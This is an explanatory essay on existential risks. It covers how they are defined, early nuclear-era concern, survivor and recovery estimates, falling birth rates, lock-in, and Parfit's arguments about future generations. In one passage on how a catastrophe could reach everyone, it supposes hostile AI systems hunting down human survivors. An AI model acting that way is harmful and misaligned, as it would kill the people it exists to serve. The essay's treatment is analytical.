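# Existential risks as threats to all future generations: which are largest and which most neglected

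## What existential risks are and what it means to compare them

An existential risk is a risk of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. People often explain why such risks form a class of their own by comparing two imaginary nuclear wars. The first kills 99% of the world's population, and civilisation recovers. The second kills everyone. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the second war at only about 1% worse than the first if only present lives count. With some eight billion people alive, that 1% is 80 million deaths. However, the survivors of the first war could have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable, which is at least hundreds of millions of years, and the second war prevents all of those lives. The second war may therefore be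 far more than 1% worse, depending on how much weight the lives of people who do not yet exist deserve, which philosophers disagree about.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

The first definition came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and a fatal crash is a personal, terminal one. At the local level, a recession is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, where the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom also counted some nonfatal outcomes as terminal, such as a life sentence in prison, so a catastrophe with billions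 of survivors can still be existential.

Bostrom's 2013 definition includes the phrases "premature" extinction and potential for "desirable" development. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in her survey of the definitions, *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), that "premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only in the heat death of the universe. Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, gives a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020): existential risks are those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, since extinction destroys potential too.

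The difficult word in both is "potential". Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and has a 99% chance of lasting until humans die out. A good future is still possible, so on a literal reading humanity has kept its potential, yet the takeover looks like a clear case of existential catastrophe. Her remedy is to measure the loss in expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Slightly simplified, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

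E(V) − E(V if C happened) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X happened)]

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. If the dictatorship makes the future nearly worthless unless it falls, its takeover removes about 99% of the expected value and passes the test easily. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% reasonable as well, so the border of the class is vague, and where it runs depends partly on what one thinks makes a future good.

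Ord divides existential catastrophes by the kind of world they leave behind. In human extinction, nobody is left alive. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive, but industrial civilisation ends and is never rebuilt. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, such a collapse must be both global and irreversible. The third kind is lock-in, where later generations live in a bad social order that they cannot undo.

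The term "global catastrophe" is much broader. It covers any disaster of worldwide scale, and most of these would not be existential. Authors set very different thresholds. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the scientific literature, cites one definition that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage and another that starts at the death of 10% of the world's population, now about 800 million people.

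Four imaginary disasters show how the classes differ. The last two are adapted from Greaves.

| Event | Aftermath | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills a billion people | Some seven billion survive, and their societies recover | Global catastrophe, not existential |
| A very large asteroid hits the Earth | Nobody survives | Human extinction |
| A nuclear war kills most people | The survivors live at subsistence level, and advanced technology never returns | Unrecoverable collapse |
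| A totalitarian regime takes over the world with the help of advanced technology | It stays in power for good | Lock-in |

The pandemic in the first row would be the deadliest event in history, but it would still leave about as many people as were alive in the early 2010s. The class of a catastrophe depends on its aftermath. Bostrom counted a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable for humanity as a whole, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would be a lock-in if it never ended, though people living through its first years could not be certain whether it would.

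Writers use "existential risk" in different ways, so two authors who give different probabilities of "existential catastrophe" may be estimating different events. According to *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, writers more often use "existential risk" for extinction alone, and ÓhÉigeartaigh does so in his review.

### The candidates

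Most of the literature deals with a small number of possible causes:

- **Natural risks**, which exist without human activity: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and other very large eruptions, and exploding stars.
- **Anthropogenic risks**, which human activity creates: nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence, and technologies that nobody has yet foreseen.

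Pandemics that arise without engineering are hard to classify as either natural or human-caused. The pathogen comes from nature, but its spread depends on farming, cities and air travel. ÓhÉigeartaigh therefore groups such pandemics with the human-caused threats, and Ord, who puts "naturally" in quotation marks, leaves them out of his total for natural risk.

The division between natural and anthropogenic risks matters because the evidence for them is so different. Humans have survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which limits how dangerous they can plausibly be. There is no comparable record for nuclear arsenals, let alone for technologies still in development. The EA Forum's *Anthropogenic existential risk* notes that Ord thinks anthropogenic risk over the next century is about a thousand times the natural risk. The anthropogenic risk is also much less certain.

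These are causes, while extinction, collapse and lock-in are outcomes, and one cause can lead to more than one outcome. Bostrom listed nuclear war among the sudden ways to go extinct, but added that some people might survive it and live in a collapsed civilisation.

### "Largest" and "most neglected"

A risk can be the largest because it is the most probable, because it would kill the most people now alive, or because it would cost the whole future the most. These can give different answers even from a single set of numbers. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* puts the chance of human extinction in the next century at over 3%, and cites a survey that suggested a chance of over 10% for a catastrophe that kills more than a billion people. Both numbers are rough, but they serve for an illustration:

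- By probability, the disaster that kills a billion is the larger risk, by about three to one.
- By expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number killed), extinction is larger. In a world of 10 billion people, 3% of everyone is 300 million, against 100 million for 10% of a billion.
- By cost to the whole future, extinction is larger still, perhaps by a factor of millions if every later generation counts.

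The measures differ even more for lock-in. A permanent dictatorship might come to power without killing anybody, so it would rank last by deaths but close to extinction by its damage to the future.

"Most neglected" is just as loose, since it can refer to money, people or political attention. 80,000 Hours reports that climate change receives more than ten times the investment that engineered pandemics do. The same guide estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend and keep them under human direction. It puts the number in the tens for many other risks. A risk can also get far more political attention than money or staff. AI is constantly discussed in public, for example, but few people work on controlling it. And a risk with a large budget can still be neglected in proportion to its size, so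 ranking risks by money or staff alone does not settle where more work is most needed.

### Where the question came from

The idea that humans could die out from natural causes is fairly new. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, reports that most scientists denied that any species could go extinct until the zoologist Georges Cuvier identified the bones of mammoths and mastodons. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the only thing scientists agreed might kill all of humanity was the slow running-down of the universe.

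Nuclear weapons changed this. On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", on what a nuclear war would do. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* calls it his most celebrated broadcast. The following July, Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists issued a joint warning, published by Pugwash as *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), in which they spoke as members of a species "whose continued existence is in doubt". The danger they feared was radioactive fallout. By the early 1980s the concern had moved to nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail across the world. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped publicise it, also tried to estimate how many future lives extinction would prevent. He wrote in 1983 that if the population stayed constant and humanity lasted another 10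 million years, some 500 trillion people were yet to come, so the stakes were a million times greater than in a war that killed hundreds of millions. A year later the philosopher Derek Parfit published the comparison between killing 99% of people and killing all of them.

In *The Precipice*, Ord remarks that Cold War philosophers discussed existential risks as "nuclear ethics" because one risk dominated all the others, and that the conversation faded when the Cold War ended. In *The End of the World* (1996), John Leslie considered a wider range of causes and put the chance of extinction over the next five centuries at about 30%. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom grouped the causes under one concept and ordered them by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology headed his list of sudden extinctions, with nuclear war second, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and a genetically engineered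 pathogen fifth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, and it has not lasted. In Ord's 2020 table, AI comes first, engineered pandemics rank far above nuclear war, and nanotechnology has no line of its own. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees gave civilisation perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres think that number has little scientific value, though they grant that it brought the subject attention.

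The founders of 80,000 Hours focused first on global poverty, then on factory farming, and then on future generations, which led them to ask which existential risks "were the biggest and most neglected". Their current answer is advanced AI. Their ranking is not independent of Ord's, because 80,000 Hours lists him as a trustee. It also concedes that people who choose to work on these risks probably overestimate them.

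Some researchers doubt that existential risks should be ranked as a list of separate causes. Beard and Torres describe a more recent strand of work, rooted in disaster studies and environmental science, that looks at global systems instead. The older method traces a chain from one trigger to one catastrophe and tries to break it. In their view, that works only if a few fairly simple chains could lead to disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review lends this some support, since he finds pandemics and nuclear war more plausible as contributors to extinction than as its sole cause. The ranking is still useful for deciding where to send money and people, but its entries overlap.

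### How to read a probability

Authors state these probabilities per year, per century or "by 2100", and the numbers mean little until they cover the same period. If the risk is the same every year, with annual probability p, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For small risks this is very close to n × p. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study that uses the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 per year. Over a century that limit becomes 100 in 870,000, or 1 in 8,700. There are 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, so the limit "by 2100" is about 1 in 11,800.

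Simple multiplication fails for larger risks. A constant 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, because a catastrophe can end humanity only once. Leslie's 30% over five centuries works out at about 7% per century. It sounds more alarming than Ord's 1 in 6 for a single century, and it is less than half as high. (Ord's figure also covers collapse and lock-in, which pushes it up.)

Forecasts of risk "by 2100" cover a shorter period the later they are made. A forecast made in 2003 covered 97 years, while Ord's century runs from 2020 to 2120. At a constant rate, a risk of 1 in 6 per century is about 13% for the 74 years from 2026 to 2100.

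A constant yearly risk is a fair assumption for asteroids but a poor one for new technology. A pathogen that nobody can yet make adds nothing to this year's risk, but the decade in which it becomes easy to make could hold most of the risk for the century. An average yearly figure for such a danger may not match the risk in any actual year.

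## How a catastrophe could end all future generations

A disaster can end humanity only if three defences all fail. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) calls them prevention, response and resilience. Prevention stops the disaster from starting, response contains it while it is small, and resilience lets some people survive if the first two fail.

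### Three stages and their probabilities

Asteroid impacts are natural, but people can cause other disasters in many ways. A small group might cause one without knowing that its work is dangerous, by accidentally releasing something it knows is dangerous, or on purpose. Millions of people can also do damage together. For decades people burned fossil fuels without understanding the effect on the climate, and they have continued partly because no country gains much by stopping alone. These cases need different remedies. Stricter laboratory rules, for example, make accidents rarer but do little to stop terrorists.

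Disasters can become global at very different speeds. An asteroid impact may do worldwide damage almost at once, leaving no time to respond while the damage is still local. A nuclear war grows in a few enormous steps, since a handful of people can order launches that destroy whole countries. An epidemic grows in many small steps, so an early response achieves far more than a late one. If cases double every week, a ten-week delay multiplies them by about a thousand.

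Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people because humans live in nearly every kind of environment, submarine crews spend months out of contact, and a few isolated peoples hardly meet outsiders. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see only a few ways for a disaster to reach all of them. It could be everywhere on Earth, like the radiation from a nearby gamma-ray burst. People could carry it with them, like a pathogen with a long incubation period. Or an adversary could hunt down the survivors, which is one fear about hostile AI systems. A disaster that didn't reach everyone could still cause extinction indirectly, such as through years of famine under a darkened sky or by destroying some ability that people need in the long run.

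The probability of extinction from a given risk is the product of three probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(start) × P(global, given start) × P(extinction, given global)

In an invented example, a disaster has a 20% chance of starting this century, a 10% chance of becoming global if it starts, and a 5% chance of killing everyone if it becomes global. The risk of extinction is then 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any of the three probabilities halves that risk to 1 in 2,000. But cutting two percentage points from the first probability lowers the risk by a tenth, while cutting two points from the third lowers it by two fifths.

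It therefore makes sense to ask which of the three probabilities is cheapest to halve. A large asteroid that hit the Earth would almost certainly cause global damage, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food. For most other risks, they recommend spending on all three defences, because the cheap measures for any one of them soon run out.

The formula treats each risk separately, but one disaster can change the odds of another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, a terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, where crowding forced crews to give up their usual taxi route and two airliners collided on the runway. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a larger example, in which a world damaged by nuclear war cannot find the resources to divert an asteroid. He still considers total extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats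 combined.

### How few survivors would be enough

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of them would leave 830,000, roughly the population of San Francisco. Whether humanity could continue from there depends first on the minimum viable population, the smallest group likely to keep reproducing over many generations. In her 2020 research on civilisational collapse, Luisa Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. The number of survivors would be 830 times the top of that range, and 83 times the minimum if it were actually 10,000.

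A group below the minimum may also survive. Rodriguez points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their population grew despite higher rates of several genetic diseases.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Rodriguez's view of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.15 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 830 million | Very unlikely |
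| 99.99% | 830,000 | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 83,000 | Somewhat below 50% |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | Above 50% |

Her 90% and 99.99% cases include wrecked infrastructure and a much colder climate, which would make extinction more likely. The last two rows include neither.

These totals can mislead, because survivors who never meet cannot have children together. If the 830,000 lived in 83,000 bands of ten, every band would be far below the minimum. If the bands were spread evenly over the world's land outside Antarctica, they would be about 40 kilometres apart, a two-day walk if no mountains or sea lay between them. Rodriguez expects many of them to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities. To find each other, they could light fires on high ground or drive until the fuel went stale, which takes about five years for petrol and ten for diesel. People who had just lived through a plague might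 avoid strangers for years, but she thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all do so for a whole generation.

Distance also protects people, since a drought that wipes out one group may not touch the next. If there are k groups, and each has a probability q of dying out independently of the others, the probability that all of them die out is qᵏ. For 800 groups of 1,000 people, each with a 99% chance of dying out, this is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. For 80 groups of 10,000 with the same 99% chance, it is 45%. But larger groups should be safer, and Rodriguez would not put the chance that a group of 10,000 dies out above 90%. At 90%, the probability that all 80 groups die out is about 1 in 5,000.

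These results depend heavily on the assumption, as she says, that each group survives or dies out independently of the others. If there is a 5% chance that a single cause kills every group, such as a run of years in which nothing grows anywhere, the probability of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. A shared cause is most plausible if only one region stays habitable, because a single drought or war could then reach everyone left.

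### What recovery would depend on

Survivors would first need food. The stores left after a collapse would feed billions of people for a few months to a year. By Rodriguez's rough estimate, they would feed 800,000 people for at least fifty years if none of it spoiled, but most of it would spoil sooner. She expects survivors to have several years or decades to learn to feed themselves.

Survivors might not learn the skills they need in time. The Franklin expedition, over a hundred well-equipped men stranded in the Arctic, starved where Inuit hunters had lived for millennia. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers. If they died at the same rate as everyone else, 99.99% mortality would leave 100,000 to 200,000 subsistence farmers alive. Other survivors would have knives, lighters and books. Rodriguez found almost all the knowledge that lost explorers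 had lacked in a popular survival handbook.

A reply to Rodriguez's post is more pessimistic. Desperate people might hunt the best food animals to extinction, leaving the land able to support fewer hunters than it did in prehistory. And if too many people shared the remaining food equally, they could all starve. Neither side has much evidence. Rodriguez spent about an hour on some of these questions and calls her work a first step. She considered only the direct effects of a collapse, not the possibility of a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation.

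Rebuilding industry is a separate problem from staying alive. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and the video channel A Happier World has summarised his chapter. If 99% of people died, 80 million would survive, about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC. Unlike people then, the survivors would have machines to take apart and copy, a large store of written knowledge, and probably some engineers and chemists. According to the summary, industry would probably return, though perhaps only after centuries.

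History gives limited evidence that civilization would recover from a global collapse. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb, but it could draw on the rest of Japan. Rome took about 1,400 years to pass its ancient peak. According to A Happier World, no past collapse killed more than 20% of the world's people, so none of these cases shows whether the whole world could recover. Farming arose independently in several regions, which suggests that people would invent it again, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once.

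Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), says in a comment under A Happier World's summary that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or to be permanent, though he cannot rule out either. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's.

The main reason to doubt recovery is that fuel may be scarce. Early industry ran on easily mined coal, which is disappearing. In his chapter, MacAskill warns that without it, 80 million people would find it extremely hard to industrialise. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a forum post, describes easily accessible fossil fuels as a one-time endowment. Its writer mentions charcoal as a possible substitute but does not know whether it would work. Metals are less of a worry because they can be reused, and ruined cities would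 contain plenty of refined steel and copper. But reworking them takes a lot of heat, and therefore a lot of fuel.

The problem would get worse with each further collapse. *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, another forum post, compares resources to apples on a tree, where each climb is harder because earlier climbers took the low fruit. If the chance of recovery were 90% after a first collapse, 80% after a second and 70% after a third (these numbers are also invented), the chance of recovering from all three would be about 50%.

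Ord argues that New Zealand or south-eastern Australia would probably come through a nuclear winter with most of their technology and institutions intact. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* agrees that nobody is likely to attack the country, but is less confident about how it would fare after a nuclear war. Its roughly five million people would have to make the fuel, medicines and machine parts they now import. If even one such country managed this, the rest of the world could learn from it.

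### If recovery never came

A collapse without recovery would not necessarily end all future generations. By one estimate that Rodriguez cites, the Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers with the simplest tools, and perhaps a few billion subsistence farmers. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* use a million years as the lifespan of a typical mammal species. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so that lifespan would leave it another 700,000 years. If 10 million people were alive at any time during those years and lived 35 years on average, about 200 billion people would still be born, more than the roughly 117 billion born so far.

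The Earth may stay habitable for another 500 million years, and people without advanced technology would be much less likely to last that long. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore include a collapse of civilization without recovery among the slow routes to extinction. Humanity might lose the ability to stop a later threat and die out from it hundreds or thousands of years after the collapse.

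That timescale looks short if natural hazards are the only danger. The limit of 1 in 870,000 per year that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites is less than 0.12% per thousand years. He also reports the objection that the survival record of early humans does not reflect the fragility of modern civilisation. This objection matters less for survivors who no longer depend on modern systems, but they might have to live with a damaged climate or engineered pathogens, which the record does not cover either.

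### Falling birth rates

Humanity could also shrink to a vulnerable size without any disaster. Dean Spears, an economist at the University of Texas, and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that the world is heading for global depopulation. Spears defines this in an interview with Life & Letters (2025) as a world population that gets smaller generation after generation. According to a review in Reason, women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and have about 2.2 now. In the United States the number is 1.6, below the 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. Demographers expect the world population to peak at just over 10 billion later this century.

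If the whole world then settled at 1.6, the population after g generations would be roughly

N = 10 billion × (1.6 / 2.1)ᵍ

Each generation is about 76% as large as the one before. At that rate, the population would fall to 10 million in about 25 generations, or 750 years at 30 years per generation, and to 1,000 in about 59 generations, or nearly 1,800 years. The campaign group Population Connection objects to a 2023 newspaper graphic because it seemed to show humanity vanishing soon after the population peak, although the underlying research projected a decline over some 2,000 years.

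*With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) warns that a small population may die out from a threat that a larger one could survive. Low fertility therefore raises the probability of the last of the three stages. The blogger jefftk (2023), in *Perpetually Declining Population*, sums up their argument as a fall to about 560 million people within 300 to 600 years, after which even a minor disaster could cause extinction. But 560 million seems far too many people for a minor disaster to wipe out. Rodriguez thinks extinction is very unlikely when 800 million people have just lost their infrastructure and much of their farming, and 560 million with working farms and hospitals should be safer than that. The population would have to fall much further, or lose the large economy that supports modern technology, before a modest disaster threatened everyone.

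A long population decline reduces the number of future people even without a disaster. If fertility stayed at 1.6 births per woman, all the generations after any given one would add up to only 3.2 times its size (0.76 + 0.58 + 0.44 and so on), so most of the people who will ever live would already have been born.

Sources disagree about whether fertility would stay that low for 25 generations. *Depopulation and Longtermism*, an overview by Spears and Geruso, claims that a future in which people choose to have too few children to replace themselves is at least as likely as any other. A commenter in the forum thread *How do longtermists respond to With a Whimper* objects that Spears and Geruso assume a very recent pattern will last many times longer than it has so far. Housing and land limit family size today, and both would become cheaper as the population fell. Effective birth control is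 also new, and for most of history people had children whether or not they particularly wanted them. Dave Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, accuses the book of dismissing the possibility that later generations will want more children.

Large families could also become more common because they have more descendants. If 1% of the 10 billion belonged to communities that averaged three children per woman and kept all their children, while everyone else averaged 1.6, the communities would grow from 100 million to 1.2 billion in seven generations, and the rest of the population would shrink to about 1.5 billion. The total would then start to rise again. This result depends on all the children staying. If 30% of them left and adopted the habits of the majority, those who stayed would only replace their parents, and the communities would stop growing. It is hard to see how anyone could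 predict the balance between births and departures for the next 750 years, so the projection is more useful as a warning about today's rates than as a forecast of extinction.

### Lock-in

A lock-in could leave more people alive than there are today, so we can't judge how likely or how bad it is by counting survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such outcomes out of their model. The model's last stage concerns whether anyone will survive, and the corresponding question for a lock-in is whether a worldwide regime will ever fall.

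A regime would have to be very stable to last forever. With a 1% chance of falling each year, it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. For a 99% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of falling would have to be no more than about 1 in 100 million. No government in history has come close. Past rulers died, quarrelled over the succession and lost wars to their neighbours, but a world state would have no rival states to fight, and AI systems might do its surveillance and policing without ageing or changing sides. The record of past governments may therefore be a poor guide to how long it would last.

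Extinction leaves nobody to reverse it, while people under a lock-in that seems permanent may still have a small chance of ending it. One locked-in regime might keep people fairly comfortable and only block further progress, while another might keep most of them in misery, which could be worse than extinction. A collapse could lead to either, so Belfield's question about the politics of a recovered world matters. A harsh government that controlled the first industrial state after a collapse might face no rival strong enough to remove it.

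## What the loss of future generations adds to the size of a risk

How much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that leaves survivors depends on how many people would have lived later, how well they would have lived, and whether it is a loss if they are never born.

### Parfit's argument

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, adds peace to the comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He asks which step makes the greater difference, the one from peace to the 99% war or the one from there to extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, but he himself thought the second "very much greater". His argument needs four premises, some of which he leaves unstated:

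1. The survivors of the 99% war eventually rebuild civilisation. If they never did, the smaller war would already have destroyed much of what extinction destroys.
2. The future could be very long. Parfit gives the Earth at least another billion habitable years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that history were a single day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.
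3. That future would contain more good than bad.
4. Losing this good is bad even though nobody is left to miss it.

A war that killed 99% of people would therefore kill billions and take some centuries to recover from, while a war that killed everyone would also prevent the future that would have made up nearly all of human history.

Parfit expected two different groups to object to the destruction of mankind. Classical utilitarians would object to the lost happiness, and he cites the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought destroying mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. Others think the mere sum of happiness has little value and care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would object that the highest achievements are still to come. Parfit's example was non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about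 1960.

Someone who cares mainly about science and art would find an unrecoverable collapse almost as bad as extinction, even if 10 million hunter-gatherers lived on for hundreds of thousands of years. A utilitarian would disagree, because they would count whatever happiness the hunter-gatherers had.

### How many people there could be

Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people assumes that humanity lasts 10 million years and that each person lives for about 100. That makes 100,000 successive populations, each of nearly 5 billion, the number alive when he wrote. With today's 8.3 billion, the total would be 830 trillion, or 83 trillion if humanity lasted only a million years.

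In 2013 Bostrom estimated that 10¹⁶ or more people could live in the future, 20 times Sagan's number. A billion people at any one time, each living a century, would reach that total in a billion years. Bostrom called the estimate conservative and argued that less cautious assumptions would give larger numbers and much better lives. Benjamin Todd makes a simpler calculation in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, in which one generation per century gives a million generations in 100 million years.

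The estimated number of future people depends heavily on the assumption that the population stays constant. If fertility fell to 1.6 births per woman and stayed there, all later generations together would number only about 27 billion people. Bostrom's figure is almost 400,000 times as large.

These totals also assume that nothing ends humanity early. Even a one in a thousand chance of reaching Sagan's 500 trillion is worth 500 billion lives in expectation, 60 times the number of people alive today. In 2004, by contrast, the American judge Richard Posner estimated the cost of extinction, "very conservatively", at $600 trillion, as Matthew Rendall reports. That is less than $100,000 for each person then alive, so the estimate can include little for anyone born later.

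### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked the outcomes in the expected order (83% in the British control group). The researchers then asked these participants which of the two steps between outcomes was worse. The table shows how many chose the step from 80% to everyone.

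| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
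| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one 855. The student sample had only 196. The last column covers only 71 people, whom the researchers recruited largely through effective altruism channels.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterilisation versions make the immediate deaths less vivid, and more people then choose extinction as uniquely bad, though the American result for sterilisation just misses statistical significance. The wonderful future version has a larger effect, but it also gives participants the first three of Parfit's premises. Given those premises, most people accept his conclusion, but a quarter to a third do not. The low numbers in the first row may therefore reflect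 doubts about the future as much as a belief that unborn people don't count.

Newer surveys also find that people think extinction would be bad but don't consider it the top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of Americans and Chinese people. Between 66% and 70% said that extinction within 100 years would be bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought the chance would have to reach 30% for extinction to be society's top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. In a ranking of eight issues, Americans placed extinction sixth, below healthcare and homelessness but above transport and car crashes.

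In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to become the top priority. This question roughly halved the median probability they required before extinction became the top priority, from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change how they would divide resources between extinction and other problems. People's priorities apparently depend on something other than the probabilities they report.

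### Whether never being born is a loss

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist. Extinction is bad for the people it kills, but those who would have come later never exist, so it cannot be bad for them. Anyone who holds this view rejects the fourth premise. The public seems undecided. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

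Someone with a person-affecting view can still care about future people. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands of people. He has plainly harmed them, because they would have been born whatever he did and would have escaped the disaster if he had done his job. Extinction leaves no later people to harm, so concern for future people does not by itself show that there ought to be any.

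The view has a problem when a choice affects who is born. Suppose a country uses up its natural resources, and this changes which couples meet and when they have children. The people living in the poorer country two centuries later would not have existed under a more careful policy. If their lives are worth living, the waste was not worse for them, yet it still seems wrong. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Parfit first answered it with impersonal principles, such as that more happiness is better whoever has it. In a later talk, he called that a serious mistake because many people reject such principles. A person-affecting view could instead allow that being brought into existence with a good life benefits a person. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit thought both this claim and its denial defensible. If the claim is true, extinction prevents an enormous number of benefits.

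Many people also think it wrong to have a child who would only suffer, but see no duty to have a child just because it would be happy. Applied to the whole future, this asymmetry makes suffering count against survival while happiness adds nothing in its favour. Parfit considered a similar view, in which suffering counts without limit and moderately good lives count for nothing. It implies that a future with one sufferer for every ten billion people living fairly well is worse than a future with nobody in it, which he found implausible. A defender of the asymmetry could reply that happy lives can cancel out suffering but add nothing beyond that. A future with people in it would then be neutral at best, though extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed.

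Counting every happy life creates its own problems. If enough people have lives barely worth living, their total happiness exceeds that of ten billion people with excellent lives, so the larger population counts as better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Judging populations by average happiness instead avoids it, but then whether to have a child today depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory without such results, so the flaws in one view are weak evidence for another.

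Even if never being born harms nobody, extinction might be wrong for other reasons. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns draws on contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People who never exist cannot reject anything, so on her view extinction is wrong because of what it does to the living, who may die early or in pain, or despair at having no successors. If everyone freely chose not to have children, humanity could die out without anyone being wronged. The philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself, which gives people a reason to preserve it but no duty to create as many happy people as possible. On his view, the total war is still very different from the 99% war, but the difference is the loss of humanity itself, which Sagan's 500 trillion does not measure.

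### Whether the future would be good

Parfit's third premise could also be false. A future permanently locked into cruelty could be worse than extinction, and 80,000 Hours adds the possibility that people will create sentient digital minds and mistreat them. Suppose the future will be either good or bad. If the bad future would be as bad as the good one is good, survival has positive expected value only if the good future is more likely. If the bad future would be ten times as bad, the good one needs a probability above about 91%.

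80,000 Hours replies that uncertainty is a reason to keep civilisation going and find out. This makes sense if later generations can correct what they find, which a lock-in would prevent. The chance of a bad future is therefore a reason to work against lock-in as well as extinction. How much weight that chance deserves depends on a forecast that nobody knows how to make. The Americans in Schubert and colleagues' first survey expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future also thought extinction would be worse.

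### Discounting

Economists often give a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as 145 deaths 500 years from now, or 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. At the same rate, the entire future of a population that stayed constant forever would count only as much as about 100 years of its present existence, however many trillions of people it eventually included.

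Todd gives an example against this kind of discounting. If you leave broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, the injury is just as bad in 100 years as it would be today. Money may be worth less in a century, because people will probably be richer and can invest in the meantime, but neither reason applies to the child's injury.

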